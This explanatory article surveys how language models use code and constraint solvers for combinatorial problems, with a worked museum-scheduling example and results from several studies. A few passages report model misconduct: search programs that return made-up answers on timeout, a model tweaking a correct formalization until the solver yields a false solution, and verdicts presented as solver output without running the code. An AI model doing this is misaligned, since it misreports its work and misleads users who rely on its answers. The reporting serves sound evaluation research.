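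## What changes when the model can write code?

A model without tools has to carry out a search in its own text. If it can run code, it only has to describe the problem, and a program does the search without using up the model's tokens. The model can write the search algorithm itself, or it can list variables and constraints for a solver, a conventional program that looks for values that satisfy every constraint.

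### From a description to an answer

Suppose a museum needs exactly one guide on duty each day of the week. Six guides have each offered a fixed set of days, and the museum must accept all of a guide's days or none.

| Guide | Days offered |
|---|---|
| Ana | Wednesday, Friday |
| Ben | Monday, Thursday, Sunday |
| Cleo | Tuesday, Wednesday, Saturday |
| Dev | Monday, Thursday, Saturday |
| Eva | Tuesday, Sunday |
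| Finn | Thursday, Friday, Sunday |

This is an exact cover problem, in which the solver must choose sets that together contain every item exactly once. Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, explain the idea with an abstract puzzle by the computer scientist Donald Knuth that has the same structure. To formalize it, the model gives each guide a variable that equals 1 if the museum accepts the guide and 0 if it does not. Each day then becomes an equation:

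```
Monday      Ben + Dev          = 1
Tuesday     Cleo + Eva         = 1
Wednesday   Ana + Cleo         = 1
Thursday    Ben + Dev + Finn   = 1
Friday      Ana + Finn         = 1
Saturday    Cleo + Dev         = 1
Sunday      Ben + Eva + Finn   = 1
```

A solver can finish this problem without guessing. Monday and Thursday together force Finn to be 0. Friday then makes Ana 1, Wednesday makes Cleo 0, Tuesday makes Eva 1 and Saturday makes Dev 1. That leaves Ben at 0, so Ana, Dev and Eva cover the week. Harder problems also require guesses, and the solver does the backtracking.

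Suppose the model leaves out the Friday equation. Ben and Cleo satisfy the other six, although nobody is on duty on Friday. If the museum also wants as few guides as possible, the solver will choose Ben and Cleo and correctly report that no smaller team satisfies its equations. The program runs without an error, even though the answer is wrong. Adding a constraint that isn't in the problem can instead rule out every correct answer. If the model adds a requirement that every guide must work, the solver reports that no solution exists.

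*Solving a corn puzzle with CP-SAT* (Patrick, 2026) gives an everyday example, a 3D-printed puzzle in which clumps of corn kernels must cover a cob without gaps. Patrick expected Claude to write a backtracking program, but it used CP-SAT, a solver from Google, with one variable for each way of placing each piece. Patrick had to correct some of the piece shapes first, so the difficulty lay in describing the puzzle.

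### Should the model write the search too?

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the work a model should leave to a solver. It used 100 combinatorial problems, including bus driver scheduling, Golomb rulers and nonograms. Of these, 58 require any valid solution and 42 require the best one. Each problem came in many sizes, for a total of 4,577 instances.

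GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a program for each problem in three ways. In the first, they designed their own search in ordinary Python. In the second, they described the problem to the CP-SAT solver through its Python interface. In the third, they described it in MiniZinc, a language for stating such problems, and CP-SAT again did the search. One prompt asked only for a correct program, and another also asked for efficiency techniques such as tighter bounds. The models had up to four rounds to fix programs that crashed, ran too slowly or gave badly formatted output, but they were not told whether their answers were right.

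The table shows the share of instances solved correctly within 256 seconds, first with the plain prompt and then with the efficiency prompt.

| Model | Own Python search | Python with solver | MiniZinc with solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 63.4% → 63.0% | 70.2% → 71.1% | 52.2% → 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6% → 64.0% | 71.6% → 72.2% | 54.4% → 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.1% → 29.5% | 43.9% → 36.5% | 30.0% → 26.9% |

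Python with the solver worked best for every model. MiniZinc scored lower with the same solver, probably because the models know the language less well than Python. But when a MiniZinc program returned an answer, that answer was the most likely to be right. With the plain prompt, 89% to 92.5% of MiniZinc answers passed the check, compared with 84% to 89% for Python with the solver and 61% to 86% for the models' own searches.

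Some of the search programs that the models wrote returned a made-up answer when they ran out of time. GPT-5.3-Codex's program for packing squares put every square in the same corner. One of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs returned an arbitrary path, with a comment in the code to "hope for the best".

Asking for efficiency did not make the typical program faster in either Python version, and 40% to 63% of the instances solved under both prompts took longer. Wang and colleagues trace the losses to a "heuristic trap", in which the model adds an unproven shortcut. On one problem, GPT-5.3-Codex added a bound that sometimes excluded the best solution, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 43%.

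The name suits DeepSeek-V3.2 better than the other two models, whose overall accuracy rose or fell by less than four percentage points. On problems where the models added unproven bounds, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost an average of 6.7 points, while GPT-5.3-Codex gained 2.8. Leaving the search to the solver is still the safer default, but the stronger models often chose sound shortcuts.

Even the best combination failed on more than a quarter of instances, mostly because it ran out of time. A solver prunes the search tree far better than a model can, but on hard problems the tree still grows exponentially.

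### Why a program solves the wrong problem

When the solver returned a wrong answer, the cause was usually an error in the translation. In runs that used the plain prompt and Python with the solver, 12 problems produced nine tenths of the answers that the reference checker rejected as impossible, and the researchers examined those 12.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping constraints | 38% | The model encodes most of a long list of rules but skips one or two |
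| Misjudging the output format | 36% | In a kidney-exchange problem, all three models recorded unmatched pairs in a way the checker did not accept |
| Recalling a standard problem | 16% | A buyer may skip unneeded markets, but two models required a visit to every city, as in the traveling salesman problem |
| Misreading special values | 10% | GPT-5.3-Codex took a fuel cost of 0 to mean "no road", when it meant a free move |

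These shares are rough because the researchers assigned most problems to a single main cause. The format errors are also weak evidence of misunderstanding, since the instructions often did not specify the convention.

Dropped constraints are especially hard to catch because the solver still finds a valid solution to the remaining ones, so the model gets no signal to try again. The failure resembles the omissions models make when they list solutions, since a faithful translation has to include every constraint. But code leaves the model with far fewer items to keep track of, because these problems have roughly 4 to 10 written constraints, while their possible solutions can number in the billions.

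The solver can sometimes reveal the omission. Skaisgiris and colleagues work with Zebra puzzles, which are logic grids with exactly one solution, so if the solver finds a second one, the model has missed or weakened a clue. The same test would expose the missing Friday in the museum's schedule only if the museum knew that just one schedule was possible, and most practical problems have many valid answers.

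*From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) addresses the case where the solver finds no solution. A program identifies a minimal set of constraints that cannot all hold, and the model decides whether it misstated one of them or the problem is impossible. When a problem is impossible, a model can mistakenly change a correct description until the solver returns a false solution. A weaker model did this on 79% of impossible problems when it saw only a general error message, compared with 7% when it saw the conflicting constraints. The test had only 14 such problems.

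### Code against reasoning in text

*PEA* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1 with and without code, whereas *Formalize, Don't Optimize* did not test models without it. The researchers first asked the models to write out every ordering of a set of short strings. All three listed all 120 orderings of five strings. With six strings, which have 720 orderings, GPT-4o listed 85% and o1 only 14%. With seven, which have 5,040, no model listed more than 0.3%, partly because the models gave instructions for generating the list instead of writing it out.

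In the PEA method, the model writes one function that checks a candidate solution, one that generates the candidates and one that combines the results. The table compares these programs with chain-of-thought answers from the same models.

| Task | GPT-4o, text | GPT-4o, program | o1, text | o1, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability, 199 formulas | 1% | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| Game of 24, 100 hard games | 2% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
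| Blocks World, 500 shortest plans | 23% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Package delivery, 285 plans | 15% | 27% | 72% | 100% |

On the package delivery task, GPT-4o wrote a simple program that hit the 30-second limit 207 times, while o1 wrote one that skipped useless moves. Writing a clever search was worthwhile here because no solver was available to provide one.

The comparison favors code in one respect, because a single program handled a whole task. The program first had to pass a test on a known example, so one good program could earn a perfect score, while in text the model had to solve each problem separately. But reuse is also a real advantage of programs. Once written, o1's program took about 0.1 seconds per formula, compared with 206 seconds for o1's chain of thought.

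Newer comparisons are more mixed. In November 2026, Skaisgiris and colleagues reported that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved 6.5% of the largest puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark in text, and 88.5% when it translated the clues for a solver and could revise its translation. On the smallest puzzles, it scored about 99% in text and 98% with the solver. The text answers had a limit of only 4,096 tokens, which may explain much of the gap on large puzzles. Across all sizes, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 91.7% without a solver, compared with Qwen's 95% with one.

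The researchers also made larger puzzles and raised the limit to 30,720 tokens. gpt-oss-20b solved 85% of these puzzles with the solver, but ran out of tokens on every attempt without it.

On small problems, translating the problem for a solver can introduce more errors than the solver removes. Sarkar tested gemma 4 31B on 77 problems of seven kinds. The model scored 98.7% with a chain of thought and 84.4% with a solver, which rose to 89.6% after repairs. The solver version was perfect on six kinds but scored zero on staff scheduling before repairs, because the model misstated rules that involved counting.

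Code can help a model even without a sophisticated solver, because a computer can try so many candidates that a crude search often succeeds. In *MathConstraint*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained more from Python than any other model, and 60% of its Python calls were brute-force loops.

### Does the unaided limit still matter?

Some researchers argue that a model's limits in text matter little once it can run code. Lin and Xu (2025) give a theoretical version in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, while checking them in text takes tokens for every number. For any token budget, then, some problems are too large to work through in text but can be solved with a program. This doesn't guarantee that the model will write the program correctly. Lin and Xu also count the program's output toward the budget, so a program that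 generates every ordering of ten letters would have to save them to a file, because printing them into the conversation would exceed the budget.

In one set of experiments, Qwen3-8B learned to use Python on competition mathematics. Of 512 hard problems, with 256 attempts at each, 15.4% were solved only by the model with Python and 1.8% only by the text-only model. Python still raised the score by about nine percentage points on the problems that another model had rated least suited to computation. Only the model with Python appears to have had extra reinforcement learning, but that probably doesn't explain the gain, since Yue and colleagues found that such training usually lowers scores when a model has hundreds of attempts.

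The practical evidence supports this. An exact solver greatly improved results on Guo and colleagues' long swap problems, and models that could not list the moves of a large Tower of Hanoi could write a program to do it. Math Misery?'s *Can your AI solve this HexSum (5, 20) Maze puzzle?* (2026) gives an example from ordinary use, a honeycomb puzzle with 91 numbered cells. The player must find a route that visits every cell except the center once, and divide it into stretches that each add up to 20. The numbers on the route total 600, so there must be exactly 30 stretches.

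In a blogger's informal trial, Claude Fable 5.1 solved the puzzle by writing a C program, while ChatGPT gave up, possibly because it ran out of time. A single trial like this can't support a comparison between the two. The puzzle also suits code unusually well, because its rules are exact and a solution is easy to check.

Others argue that the limit remains wherever a problem is hard to formalize or its answer is hard to check. Shojaee and colleagues go further and question how a model that cannot reliably follow a sequence of steps could write complex code. The PEA results are evidence against this, at least for standard problems. GPT-4o solved only 2 of 199 formulas in text but wrote a program that solved all of them.

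The case is stronger when it rests on errors in translating a problem into formal language. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) explains that a formal system can guarantee that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement matches the original text. A model checking its own work may miss the mismatch. *VeriSimpl* (2026) compares a solver's results with the model's own reasoning about simplified versions of a problem. In rare cases, the two agreed on a wrong answer because the model had misread the text the same way both times. In one shift-scheduling problem, it misinterpreted "start time".

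Translation into code can fail even for a trivial puzzle, as it did in the Sokoban corridors, and legal texts leave more room for mistakes. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that translating legal reasoning into code often introduced incorrect assumptions. Models also sometimes gave a definite verdict as if it came from the solver, without running the code. When the researchers ran it, the result was neutral.

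Some problems remain hard even when the rules are exact and a perfect checker is available. *Codoku* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents Python programs with missing variable names, numbers and operators. The agent had to fill the gaps so that the program followed a prescribed path and returned the right outputs. It could run code, write its own search scripts and use the checker, within a limit of one hour and $15 per puzzle.

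Claude Opus 5 solved 50% of the large puzzles and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 54%, while the best of three open-weight models solved 22%. Doubling GPT-5.6 Sol's time, money and number of requests added only eight solutions. A large puzzle has about 366 gaps and around 10<sup>540</sup> ways to fill them, far too many to try one by one. In successful runs, the agents often used algebra to work out what values the puzzle's program must hold at certain points, then searched only the remaining possibilities.
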